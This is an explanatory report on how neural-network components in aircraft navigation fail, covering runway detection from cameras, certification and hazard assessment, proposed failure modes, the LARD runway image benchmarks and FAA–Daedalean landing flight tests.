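# Failure modes of learned components in aircraft navigation systems

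## What do learned components do in aircraft navigation?

An aircraft navigation system estimates the aircraft's position, orientation and speed, and passes the estimates to the pilots, the autopilot or both. On an airliner, the raw measurements come from satellite receivers, radio beacons on the ground, barometric altimeters, and inertial sensors, which track position by adding up accelerations and rotations. Engineers have traditionally hand-coded the software that combines these measurements, using equations that relate each measurement to position. A learned component is a part of the system whose behaviour comes from training on data instead. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, write that data essentially determine a learned algorithm's behaviour, as instructions do for a classical one. Most learned components are neural networks, which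 compute their outputs through long chains of multiplications and additions. A training program adjusts the multipliers, called weights, until the outputs match a large set of examples.

### The functions

Much of the research concerns finding the runway on approach. A network locates identifiable points (keypoints), usually the four corners of the runway, in an image from a forward-looking camera. Surveyors have already measured the corners' actual positions, so a geometric calculation can recover the camera's position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) describes a system of this kind that outputs the aircraft's three-dimensional position relative to the runway. The pipeline in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) estimates the aircraft's pose (its position and orientation).

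The estimate then goes to other systems. In the design that Thys, Macabiau and colleagues describe in *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications*, a filter combines the camera's measurements with inertial and altimeter data and sends the result to the guidance system, which passes it to the flight crew. Their analysis does not depend on whether a neural network does the image processing. Other groups have connected the estimate directly to guidance and control in simulation, according to the review of earlier work in *LARD 2.0* (2026), which presents a set of runway images for training and testing.

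During taxiing, a camera on the aircraft films the taxiway or runway ahead, and a network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance from the painted centreline and the angle between its heading and the line. A steering controller uses both estimates to turn the aircraft back towards the line.

Several proposals use learned components to position an aircraft without satellite signals, and in most of them the component is internal to the system and pilots would not look at its output. One approach uses the faint magnetic pattern that rocks in the Earth's crust give each region, which surveyors have mapped. A magnetometer on board can detect this pattern, but the aircraft's own metal and electric currents produce a much stronger magnetic signal. A learned model uses the magnetometer readings and data on what the aircraft is doing to estimate the aircraft's contribution and subtract it. A navigation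 filter then compares the cleaned reading with the map and corrects the slow drift of the inertial sensors. Other designs match pictures of the ground against stored imagery, or inspect incoming satellite signals and flag those that appear reflected or counterfeit.

Detecting other aircraft also starts from cameras. The network draws a box around each object it classifies as an aircraft, and the box's position gives the object's direction. That direction goes to a display that shows the pilot where to look or, on an uncrewed aircraft, to an automatic avoidance function. This may be the application closest to service. Guillaume Soudain, AI programme manager at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), thought an AI-based traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, according to *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, from the aviation news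 and analysis company CAPA.

Advice on avoiding a collision comes one step later, and its input is a short list of numbers instead of a picture: the other aircraft's relative position, the speeds and headings of both aircraft, and the advice already in force. The output is a score for each possible advisory, such as climb, descend, turn or do nothing, and the pilot or the autopilot flies the advisory with the best score. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, describes this function as already using machine learning in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. The older collision avoidance standard, TCAS, used rules that engineers designed scenario by scenario. The FAA writes that its successor, ACAS X, replaced those rules with risk models developed through machine learning. This uses the term "machine learning" loosely,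 since the designers of ACAS X computed its score tables by optimising over a probabilistic model of how encounters unfold. A clearer example of a learned component is the neural network that researchers have trained to replace those very large tables.

Developers normally freeze all of these models before flight. The FAA calls a frozen model "learned AI" and one that keeps adapting in operation "learning AI", and distinguishes them by whether the algorithm stays under the designer's direct control. (Engineers also speak of offline and online learning, but the FAA avoids these terms because readers might take "online" to mean an internet connection.) The FAA, as quoted by Urban Air Mobility News, reasons that a developer can assure a learned system once, during design and validation. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, includes a passage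 saying that a learning system may adapt in ways that degrade its performance and weaken its original safety profile. A frozen network run on the same computer always gives the same answer to the same image, so the randomness comes from which images the aircraft encounters.

### Why developers want them

The work on landing and positioning is largely a response to the weaknesses of radio navigation. Precision approaches increasingly depend on satellite navigation with correction signals, and Thys and colleagues point out that interference around airports can degrade or interrupt those signals. A crew that loses them during an approach has to break it off and fall back on ground beacons, but authorities are reducing the beacons to a minimum network meant for large-scale satellite outages. Cameras need no radio signal, and many airliners already carry them to help pilots monitor their surroundings,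 but they seldom earn operational credit, which is permission to fly an approach using what the camera provides.

Many airports also lack an instrument landing system, the pair of radio beams that guides aircraft down to the runway, because it requires transmitters on the ground. The C2Land project at the Technical University of Braunschweig aims to land aircraft automatically without such ground equipment, and has run flight experiments. Its system combines a camera with inertial sensors and an ordinary satellite receiver, so it still uses satellite signals.

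Developers also use learned components for tasks that are hard to specify with rules. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives runways as an example. Nobody can write down every way a runway may look through every sensor, in all weather and light, so developers collect millions of images and hope the examples cover what the specification leaves out. Speed can be another reason. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes a function built by the avionics company Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to the pilot. The engineers already knew the rules, but used a compact neural network to apply them with less computation than the algorithm it replaced.

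An ordinary camera is little use in fog or at night, and Thys and colleagues assume that weather rules out optical measurement on one approach in twenty. Developers therefore state an operational design domain (ODD) for a learned component, which is the set of conditions in which they intend it to work. For a runway detector, these might include daylight, a minimum visibility, a range of distances and approach angles, and a list of airports. The ODD partly replaces a full specification. Vidot and colleagues see two difficulties with this, since the developer must describe the domain thoroughly enough and then show that the collected data represent it. Because an ODD is written in words and a data set is a finite sample, an image can satisfy every stated condition and still resemble nothing in the training data.

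### What counts as a failure

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the guidance on system safety for transport aeroplanes, defines a failure as an occurrence after which a part no longer functions as intended, including both loss of function and malfunction. A failure mode is a specific way in which the part may fail. A failure condition is the effect on the aircraft and the people on board or nearby, given the phase of flight and the surrounding conditions. The FAA grades failure conditions by severity and sets a probability target for each grade. Industry guidelines add a design assurance level (DAL), a letter that indicates how rigorously the function must be developed.

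| Failure condition | Effect | Probability per flight hour | Usual DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | At most inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | On the order of 10⁻³ or less | D |
| Major | Significant loss of margin or rise in workload, possibly injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, a crew too burdened to be reliable, or serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
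| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less | A |

The probabilities are averages. Engineers divide the number of times they expect the condition to occur over the life of every aircraft of the type by the total hours those aircraft will fly. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to reach 10⁹ hours. The FAA treats the numbers as guidelines that supplement engineering judgement, and meeting them is not always enough. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure is. Failures count as one unless the applicant can show that they are independent, which would be difficult for two copies of the same network processing the same image.

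How serious an error is depends on what the aircraft does with the output. A runway position that is 30 metres off might be a nuisance on a display that the pilot can check against the view outside, but it might cause a crash if the aircraft uses it to land automatically in fog. Collins's altitude function is assigned DAL D because it only makes recommendations and a pilot decides.

The severity of a failure also depends a great deal on whether anyone notices it. The FAA's *AC 20-138D Change 2* (2016) covers approaches in which the aircraft's own equipment must keep it within a set distance of its path. It classifies a malfunction as major if it takes the aircraft beyond twice that distance (0.6 nautical miles on the final segment) without a warning. If the same equipment stops working, the failure is minor as long as the crew can switch to another system and proceed safely to a suitable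 airport.

Thys and colleagues derive a similar gap for precision approaches. They start from an acceptable rate of one aircraft lost in 10⁸ approaches and allow for about ten incidents per accident, which makes a risk budget of 10⁻⁷ per approach. They split it equally between lost guidance and wrong guidance, 5×10⁻⁸ each, then adjust each half for the crew's chance of recovering. Pilots who lose guidance in the last seconds can often finish the landing by eye, so the budget for lost guidance grows by a factor of 2,000, to 10⁻⁴ per approach. Misleading guidance gives pilots much less to react to, so its budget grows by a factor of only seven, to 3.5×10⁻⁷. An unnoticed error thus has to be nearly 300 times rarer than an outage. Integrity is the engineering term for how far users can trust the system to be right or to warn them in time that it is not. An error beyond the safe limit that arrives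 without a warning is called hazardous misleading information.

Learned components can fail without an obvious sign. A broken radio receiver often goes silent, but a network trained to output four runway corners will output four corners for any image, even one of a cloud bank, unless its designers add something to prevent it.

### Why conventional software assurance does not fit

A learned component can give a wrong answer because of how it was trained, even when the camera works and the processor executes every instruction correctly. The FAA distinguishes failures from errors, which include mistakes in requirements, design or implementation. Errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. Engineers can find such mistakes in simple equipment by testing it exhaustively. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA instead accepts development assurance, a planned and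 documented process that gives confidence that the developers have found and corrected their mistakes. The process is more rigorous where the consequences of a mistake are worse. For airborne software, the accepted process is the DO-178C standard.

Neural networks undermine two of the main practices it relies on. One is traceability, which requires developers to link every requirement to the code that implements it, and all code back to a requirement, so that the program contains no code without a purpose. A trained network's behaviour depends on its weights, and Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that humans cannot interpret these, which limits any direct link between them and a requirement. An engineer cannot, for example, identify the weights that implement "find the left edge of the runway".

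The other is structural coverage, a measure of how much of the program the tests have exercised. In hand-written code, a branch that no test has reached may contain behaviour that nobody has examined. A neural network has almost no branches and performs much the same multiplications and additions on every image. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that a single test case can therefore yield 100% coverage. Such a score would give developers almost no evidence of how the network handles other images.

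Existing certification standards still cover part of a learned component. The program that runs a neural network is ordinary software, and DO-178C suits it well enough, although developers must also check that the network behaves the same on the aircraft's small computer as it did on the machines that trained it. Vidot and colleagues do not expect the regulations to change for models trained before flight, since these require only that a system perform its intended function safely under all foreseeable conditions. They find a gap in the standards that tell an applicant how to show this. Regulators are still working on that gap, and EASA (2026) is taking comments until 12 August on a proposed third issue of its guidance. Vidot and colleagues' most direct concern is unintended behaviour, which mislabelled images or a poorly chosen training procedure can introduce into a network. The usual reviews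 and requirement-based tests can neither measure nor prevent it.

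## Which failure modes are proposed before testing?

Engineers list the ways a component might fail before they test it, because the list determines what they test. To build the list, they use functional hazard assessment, which works down from the aircraft's required functions to its equipment, and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which works up from the parts to the aircraft. Both methods are harder to apply when the part is a trained network.

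### Working down and working up

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes functional hazard assessment as a worksheet. Each row covers one function, such as steering the aircraft along the runway, and one way it can fail. The function either stops or keeps producing wrong results that nobody detects. For each phase of flight, from standing at the gate to landing, the analysts record the effect on the aircraft, its crew and its occupants, and how severe that effect is.

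The method doesn't depend on how a component works internally, so it applies to neural networks almost unchanged. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo's helicopter division, adds one column to the worksheet to record whether a learned component contributes to the function. Dalla Corte identifies two failure modes for a network that outputs a number: no response, and a value unacceptably far from the truth. A frozen output, where the same value keeps repeating, is a special case of the second, but Dalla Corte thinks it sometimes deserves its own analysis because its triggers and means of detection differ.

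The weakness of this approach is that "undetected wrong position" describes a faulty radio receiver as well as it does a neural network, and doesn't tell a tester which images to try. Analysts can also misclassify a failure. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) revisits a hazard assessment for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. The original assessment treated a missing warning as a loss of the warning function. Pai objects that the warning can be missing while all the equipment works, because the network did not detect the sign. This is a malfunction rather than a loss of function, and the crew would have no reason to suspect it.

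In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer divides the design into blocks and fills in a table, as *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) explains. For each block, the engineer records how it might fail, why, and the worst consequence. The engineer then combines scores for severity, frequency and chance of detection into a number that ranks the risks. This suits a pump or a pressure sensor, because engineers know how those parts behave. The smallest blocks of a neural network are its neurons, and nobody can work out how one faulty neuron would affect the estimated position of a runway corner. The table also does not cover wrong answers that come from training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) links aviation's safety record to the practice of specifying and understanding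 every step of a component, which is how engineers characterise its failure modes, but neural networks do not allow this.

One way to adapt FMEA to learned components is to list shortcomings of the training instead of broken parts. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) treats the model's "insufficiencies" as the failure modes and looks for the causes of each. Delseny and colleagues describe three errors that come with any training process. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of model cannot closely match the true relationship. Estimation error arises because the training examples are only a sample of what the aircraft will encounter. Optimisation error arises when the training program settles on weights that are not the best available. These errors are too abstract to test one by one, and most of the failure modes that engineers propose are more specific.

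### The proposed modes

The simplest proposed failure mode is a gap in the training data. Paul and colleagues report results for small networks that estimate sideways distance and heading, as the taxiing systems do. A network trained only on simulated afternoon images had an error score of 3.3 on other afternoon images and 68.9 on night images. (The score combines squared errors in distance and heading, so it does not convert to metres.) Training a network on morning, afternoon, overcast and night images together reduced the night score to 15.7, which was still four to six times its scores in the other conditions. A network trained only on night images had a higher night error score, 21.6. More night images of the same kind might therefore not help much. The networks use images shrunk to 8 by 16 grey pixels, which may contain too little information in the dark.

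Labels can be wrong as well. If an airport has moved a runway threshold since the last survey, every labelled image of that runway trains the network to locate the threshold in the wrong place. Testing may miss this error because the test labels often come from the same survey.

A network may also rely on incidental features, those that happen to appear with the runway in the training images. All the images Paul and colleagues used to calculate their scores show one simulated runway, at Grant County International Airport, from a camera on one model of Cessna. A network could score well on these images by using the contrast between the runway and the grass beside it, then fail at an airport surrounded by sand. This weakness would not lower its score, because the test images show the same runway.

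Fog, for example, is outside the ODD if the developers intended the component for clear days. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, define an ODD for a runway detector. It requires clear daylight without fog or rain, a fully visible runway with distinctive markings, and a position within a cone of normal approach paths between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out. They checked an existing set of 12,212 synthetic training images against the cone, found only about 64% inside it, and had to discard the rest before training.

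Low sun reflecting off a wet runway after rain could be an unfamiliar input within the operational design domain (ODD). Dario and colleagues distinguish changes in a scene's appearance, such as its lighting, from changes in its contents, such as a new kind of object. They separately categorize errors on images that closely resemble the training data, and concede that engineers can rarely explain these errors. Failures can also come from deliberate interference, since someone may alter an input in a way that a person would not notice but that causes the network to process it incorrectly.

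Some networks output an estimate of their own uncertainty, which may be too small. A navigation filter gives more weight to measurements with low uncertainty. If a network's position estimate is 20 metres too far left and its stated uncertainty is 2 metres, the filter will move its own estimate left, against the evidence of the inertial sensors.

Errors that persist across frames are a problem for the same filters. The filters tend to average out errors that vary randomly from one image to the next, but a shadow alongside the centreline might push every estimate to the same side for several seconds.

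The last proposed mode arises when engineers install the network. Dalla Corte notes that they usually optimise it for the aircraft's computer, for example by removing some of its connections (pruning) or storing its weights with fewer digits (quantisation). Either change can shift the outputs. Paul and colleagues warn of a similar problem with image preparation. Their network takes pictures that another program has cropped, shrunk and adjusted to a fixed average brightness, and whatever engineers verified about the network may no longer hold if the aircraft prepares its images differently.

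### The runway alignment study

Paul and colleagues, most of whom work at GE companies, apply the whole process to a hypothetical system. The system takes over after touchdown and must point the aircraft's nose along the centreline while the aircraft slows to a stop. It could, for example, serve as a backup if the pilots are incapacitated. The FAA sponsored and published the report, but it does not represent FAA policy.

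Three cameras, on the nose and each wing, feed three separate perception units. In each unit, a filter rejects images that differ too much from the training data, and a neural network computes the sideways distance and heading angle from the images that remain. The flight management system combines the results from the three units and sends commands to the autopilot. The paper considers one version that a human can override and another with no human supervision, and assumes DAL A for both. It identifies failure conditions at three levels and rates all of them catastrophic.

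| Level | Failure condition | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Whole system | Loss of lateral steering | The system stops steering the aircraft |
| Whole system | Incorrect lateral steering | The system steers the aircraft wrongly |
| Perception units | Loss of correction data | All three units stop supplying data |
| Perception units | Hazardously misleading correction data | The combined data lead the flight management system to a wrong path |
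| Neural network | Robustness failure | Noise, tilt or distortion that the training data lacked produces a wrong output |
| Neural network | Out-of-distribution input | Images change, for example after a camera update; the filter rejects them and the network gives no output |

A robustness failure in the network leads to misleading data at higher levels, while an out-of-distribution input leads to missing data, because the filter rejects the image instead of passing on a possibly wrong answer. On many approaches, missing data would be preferable, since the crew can break off and try again. Rejecting the image helps much less when the aircraft is already rolling down the runway. An update to all three cameras could also cause all three filters to reject their images during the same landing.

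To address robustness failures, the paper requires the training data to include artificially altered images that cover all known, non-adversarial variations that could affect the output in foreseeable conditions. The restriction to known variations limits this requirement a good deal, and the paper states that the requirement's quality has not been analysed.

They also accept that a network will sometimes give a wrong answer to an ordinary image. The perception unit cannot detect this because it has nothing to compare the answer with. They therefore use three units and require the flight management system to announce a failure when all three disagree for ten consecutive cycles. They describe this redundancy as a simple illustration and acknowledge that there are other solutions. The check would not catch two units that agree on the same wrong answer, which could easily happen if all three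 run the same network. An announcement is also of limited use without a human on board, unless the aircraft has some other way to steer.

They connect these risks to evidence using the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. An applicant argues that a product has three properties. Intent means that the specified behaviour is correct and complete with respect to what the stakeholders want. Correctness means that the product behaves as specified under foreseeable operating conditions. Innocuity means that any part of the product not required by the specification has no unacceptable impact. Engineers must support every premise of the argument for each property with evidence.

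Gaps in the data and wrong labels come under Intent, because its premises require development data that suit the foreseeable conditions and contain no incorrect samples. The completeness of the requirements also matters here. The study's own published requirements call for the perception unit to compute the heading angle, but none calls for it to compute the sideways distance, which the steering also needs.

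Correctness covers changes to the network between training and installation. Engineers check the network after training and optimisation, and again on the aircraft's computer or a suitable substitute. For both checks, they use separate qualification data that the developers must not see beforehand, in case they tune the network to pass.

Innocuity is harder to show, because nobody can identify which parts of a neural network are superfluous. Paul and colleagues instead require engineers to identify the component's failure conditions and mitigate each one by placing a requirement on either the component or the equipment that receives its output. For robustness failures, they trace misleading steering data to the requirement for altered training images. The evidence could be an audit of those images and test results on distorted ones. Paul and colleagues let each product's engineers choose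 the evidence, and nobody has yet supplied any for this system.

### From a proposed mode to a test

For example, suppose the ODD of Pai's sign detector allows light haze, but few of the training images contain any. Haze is then an unfamiliar input inside the ODD, and the hypothesis to test is that the detector will miss signs in haze that it would find in clear air.

The test varies only the amount of haze and measures the share of images in which a sign is present and the detector misses it. Dario and colleagues do something similar with runway images. They take 2,212 synthetic test images and apply five kinds of corruption, including fog, blur and noise, each at three strengths. Because every corrupted image has a clean original, a tester can attribute any extra errors to the corruption. Artificial fog may not look much like real fog, though.

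Pai derives the pass criterion from the hazard assessment. A missing warning counts as minor because the pilots are supposed to be looking out for the sign themselves. The fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine, allows the system to miss a sign with a probability of 4×10⁻⁴ per flight. Pai assumes an average of two signs per flight, so the allowed probability is 2×10⁻⁴ per sign.

The system takes twelve images in a row and confirms a sign if it detects one in at least six of them, so it loses the sign only if it misses it in seven or more. If the chance of a miss is p for each image, and the images are independent, the chance of losing the sign is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. This chance reaches 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai rounds p down to 0.1, so the detector passes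 if it misses the sign in no more than one image in ten. When p is 0.1, the chance of losing a sign is about 5×10⁻⁵.

That figure is surprisingly relaxed for a safety requirement, and it can mislead if testers apply it only to the average. Suppose one sign in twenty is seen in haze, and the detector misses 30% of hazy images and 8% of clear ones. The average miss rate is about 9%, which passes. But the system would lose nearly 4% of signs in haze and about one in 500 over all conditions, which is nearly ten times the target.

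The test therefore needs a separate limit for haze. Dalla Corte proposes such limits for networks that output a number. Engineers divide the ODD into groups of conditions, such as dusk with less than a kilometre of visibility, and count how often the error exceeds a safe threshold. Where the worst consequence is minor, the limit is 10% overall, minus a margin for unseen data, and 15% in the worst groups. Dalla Corte justifies the looser limit on the grounds that the aircraft spends little time in those conditions. If the sign detector missed 15% of hazy images, it would lose about 7×10⁻⁴ of the signs in haze, which is above the target but might be tolerable if haze were rare.

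The assumption of independence is a bigger concern. Pai defends it, but the images come in quick succession. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, an aircraft covers about 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 while it brakes. The system must detect signs from up to 85 metres away, so it has little more than a second to recognise one. If haze hides the sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. In the extreme case, all twelve images succeed or fail together, voting doesn't help, and the system loses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target. Testers can check for this by running whole sequences through the system and counting the signs it loses.

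### Can the list be complete?

A list of failure modes can be complete at the level of outputs, because an output is either missing, acceptable or wrong. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on the safety standard for car electronics, makes a similar argument. Faults in a training set or a learning algorithm are specific to machine learning, but they can only make the component give an incorrect output for some input. Ordinary software usually fails in the same way, so the existing methods of failure analysis still apply. Paul and colleagues similarly make their list complete by defining a network's failure conditions to include any behaviour that could contribute to a higher-level failure.

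Such a list is complete, but testers cannot do much with it. A list of specific triggers, such as haze, shadows and camera updates, is more useful, but nobody can show that it is complete. Paul and colleagues state that their own failure conditions are not exhaustive. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) compares FMEA with another method, System Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts model the controls and feedback between components, including the people involved, and look for unsafe states of the whole system. This method may uncover hazards that a block-by-block table misses, but it still depends on which hazards the analysts think of.

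The gap weakens the argument for Innocuity. Paul and colleagues reason that if engineers have mitigated every identified failure condition, no part of the network can have an unacceptable impact. This follows only if the engineers have identified every failure condition, which Paul and colleagues concede in a footnote is hard to prove for systems operating in the real world. Without that proof, the argument covers only the failures that engineers have identified.

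In-flight monitors are usually expected to cover whatever the list omits. A monitor can detect a wrong output without identifying the cause. For example, it can flag a camera whose heading disagrees with the other two, whether the cause is a shadow or a cracked lens. This makes monitors useful, but their designers also have to decide what to look for. Dario and colleagues exclude fog from their ODD, but the monitor that enforces the ODD checks only the aircraft's position and orientation, because the image set has no weather records. It therefore accepts their artificially fogged images, and other monitors have to catch them.

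Paul and colleagues leave open how to define an abnormal image precisely enough to build a good input filter. One option is to train a second network to recognise unfamiliar images, which avoids relying on an expert to choose the parameters. As Dalla Corte points out, this adds another learned component to the aircraft, and engineers would need a list of failure modes for it too.

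## What goes wrong when a camera locates the runway?

Estimating an aircraft's position from a camera image of the runway takes several steps, only some of which use a neural network. Each step can fail differently, and the final geometric calculation can turn a tiny error in the image into a large error in position.

### From image to position

*LARD 2.0* describes a pipeline with three stages. First, a neural network searches the whole image and draws a box around the runway. A program cuts out that part of the image and passes it to a second network, which locates the runway's four corners. The third stage, which needs no learning, matches the corners to their surveyed positions in a database and solves for the pose.

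Engineers call this calculation the Perspective-n-Point problem, where n is the number of points. The unknowns are the six numbers of the pose. For any trial pose, camera geometry predicts where each corner should appear in the image. Each corner supplies two equations, one for horizontal position and one for vertical, so four corners supply eight equations for six unknowns. The detected positions are never exact, so usually no pose satisfies all eight. The program looks for the pose that minimizes the sum of the squared distances between predicted and detected corners. Some in-flight integrity checks use the remaining mismatch.

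### The effect of one pixel

Distance is usually the least certain part of the result, because it depends heavily on how wide the runway looks. A runway w metres wide at a distance of d metres appears p = f × w / d pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. For a runway 45 metres wide and 5 km away, with a focal length of 3,000 pixels, p is 27.

Solving the formula for distance gives d = f × w / p. If the network measures the runway as 26 pixels wide, the estimated distance is 5,192 metres, and if it measures 28 pixels, the estimate is 4,821 metres. Each pixel therefore shifts the estimate by about 185 metres. Two corners that are each half a pixel off, in opposite directions, can cause a one-pixel error.

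The effect grows with the square of the distance. At 1 km, the same one-pixel error shifts the estimate by only about 7 metres. Sideways position is also much less sensitive to pixel errors. If the runway in the example is 3 km long, one pixel of sideways error between its near and far ends shifts the aircraft's estimated sideways position by about 4 metres.

This example uses only the near end of the runway, and a calculation with all four corners would be somewhat more accurate. In the example, a two-pixel error puts the estimated position about 370 metres out. This agrees with *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, which reports that errors above two pixels can put the estimated position hundreds of metres out on a typical approach, mostly along the direction of flight.

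Accuracy depends on the camera as well as the network. The images in *LARD 2.0* are 1,024 pixels across and cover a 60-degree field of view, which implies a focal length of about 890 pixels. At 6 km, the greatest distance in the set, a 45-metre runway is less than 7 pixels wide, and a one-pixel error in that width changes the estimated distance by about 900 metres. At 280 metres, the shortest distance, the same error changes the estimate by about 2 metres.

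The *Mechanistic Interpretability* paper also reports that a network located corners in these images with a median error of 1.9 pixels on the test set, which the paper describes as typically acceptable for calculating the pose. Whether it is acceptable depends heavily on distance. At 6 km, an error of this size in the runway's measured width could put the estimated distance anywhere from about 4.7 to 8.4 km. The mean error was higher, at 4.4 pixels, because some images gave very large errors. In many of those images, most of the runway was hidden or part of it was outside the picture.

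### The LARD benchmarks

Developers need many labelled images to train and test such networks, but few images of real landings are public. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection, 2023) introduced an open dataset to fill this gap. Its team defined a cone of positions that an aircraft might occupy on approach and used Google Earth Studio to generate images from inside it, which a program could label automatically. The team also labelled images from real landing footage by hand, but stopped at 103 because the work was slow.

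*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) says the footage came from YouTube channels. It compares a real image with generated ones and finds the runway's surroundings very similar, although the weather differs. The comparison was made by eye, and a network may respond to differences in texture or sharpness that a person would ignore.

*LARD 2.0* reports that the first LARD dataset covered only airports with one runway, while airports with two or more handle 80% of commercial air traffic. Some of its camera positions also produced unrealistic landings. The second version covers 260 of the world's busiest airports and has a narrower operational design domain.

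| Condition | Range in the LARD 2.0 ODD |
|---|---|
| Distance before the runway threshold | 280 to 6,000 m |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | Up to 3° either side |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 5° nose-up |
| Roll | Up to 30° beyond 4.5 km, 15° between 4.5 and 2.5 km, 10° closer in |
| Heading relative to the runway | Up to 24° off beyond 2.5 km, 18.5° closer in |
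| Runway | Striped threshold markings present |
| Weather | Optimal |

The images come from five sources. Google Earth Studio, ArcGIS and Bing Maps lay satellite pictures over a model of the terrain, and Google Earth Studio adds three-dimensional buildings. The flight simulators X-Plane and Microsoft Flight Simulator render an artificial world. The set contains about 110,000 images. The team reserved roughly half of the airports for testing, so a network trained on the other half is tested on runways that were not in its training images.

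The team discarded images with badly degraded or missing runway markings. These were faults in the satellite imagery, but paint on real runways wears away too, and the benchmark does not test for worn markings.

The published scores measure only the first stage, which draws the box. A box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. The network gives each box a confidence score, and lowering the confidence cut-off finds more runways but also produces more false boxes. Average precision summarises this trade-off as a number between 0 and 1. The overall score is the average of this number over a range of overlap requirements.

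The team trained one detector only on runways for which the aircraft was inside the ODD, and another on these plus borderline cases, in which at least one angle or distance was outside its normal range but within twice the limit.

| Training runways | Test runways | Overall score | 50% overlap | 75% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside ODD | Inside ODD | 0.697 | 0.967 | 0.812 |
| Inside ODD | Inside and borderline | 0.650 | 0.908 | 0.754 |
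| Inside and borderline | Inside ODD | 0.627 | 0.870 | 0.726 |
| Inside and borderline | Inside and borderline | 0.694 | 0.967 | 0.805 |

The second detector's score of 0.870 is low mostly because the test counts borderline runways as false detections, even though they are really there. The team therefore devised an extended score that accepts whichever set of borderline runways gives the detector its best result. On this score, the two detectors are almost equal at 50% overlap, with 0.965 and 0.969. Yet the first found only 4,632 of the 8,178 borderline runways, while the second found 7,808. The extended score is useful for comparing detectors, but it hides this difference, which would matter if an aircraft drifted out of the cone.

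A 50% overlap is also a loose requirement. If the true box is 20 pixels wide and the network draws it 5 pixels too far to the left, the overlap is 60% and the box counts as correct. A score of 0.967 therefore shows that the detector usually finds the runway, but not how precisely the next stage can place the corners.

To study domain shift, the team trained eleven more detectors that differed only in their image sources. Five used a single source, five used all but one, and one used all five. The detector trained on all five had the best average score. The one trained only on X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on all the others, probably because it had overfitted to the simulator's runway models and textures. Detectors trained on ArcGIS or Bing Maps worked reasonably well on each other's images but less well on those from Google Earth Studio and Flight Simulator. Among the single-source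 detectors, the one trained on Google Earth Studio did best on images from other sources, which the team attributes to Google Earth Studio's mix of satellite pictures and three-dimensional objects.

Leaving one image source out of training lowered the detector's scores only slightly, which is encouraging because the detector then had to handle a style of image it had not been trained on. But every test image was synthetic. Glare, motion blur, dirt and weather degrade images from a real camera, and the experiments do not measure how much they would lower the scores.

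### The FAA and Daedalean flight tests

In an older project that provides evidence from real flights, the FAA and Daedalean, a Swiss company developing flight control software, studied a landing system for small aircraft in 2020 and 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo et al., 2021) describes a prototype meant for daylight, visibility above 4 km and distances between 0.3 and 2 nautical miles. The FAA released the report in May 2022 (AVweb, 2022).

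The prototype's second network outputs six quantities that describe the runway's outline, including the vanishing point, where the two long edges would meet if extended, and the distance in pixels from that point to the threshold. It outputs these rather than the positions of the runway's corners because trees can hide corners, and a small error in a corner can distort the angle between the runway's edges, on which the height estimate depends. A formula converts the six quantities and the runway's width into a pose, and a filter smooths the result from one image to the next.

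The developers labelled over 200,000 real images from 14 airports and added 30,000 synthetic ones. On 31 March 2021 they flew the system in Florida on a Cessna 182, with FAA staff on board. They made eighteen approaches, not counting the landings back at base. The design included a detector for unfamiliar images, but it was not ready, so they switched it off. They compared the system's output with GPS, which they assumed to be accurate to about 10 metres.

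| Runway | Earlier approaches used in training | Test approaches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all, with interruptions of a few seconds during deliberately sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance on all, but distance and height slightly too low on at least one |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance on all, starting later as the light faded |

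The interruptions were partly a hardware problem. The onboard computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds. Between runs, the software extrapolated the runway's position from the rotation of the image, but this failed during sharp turns.

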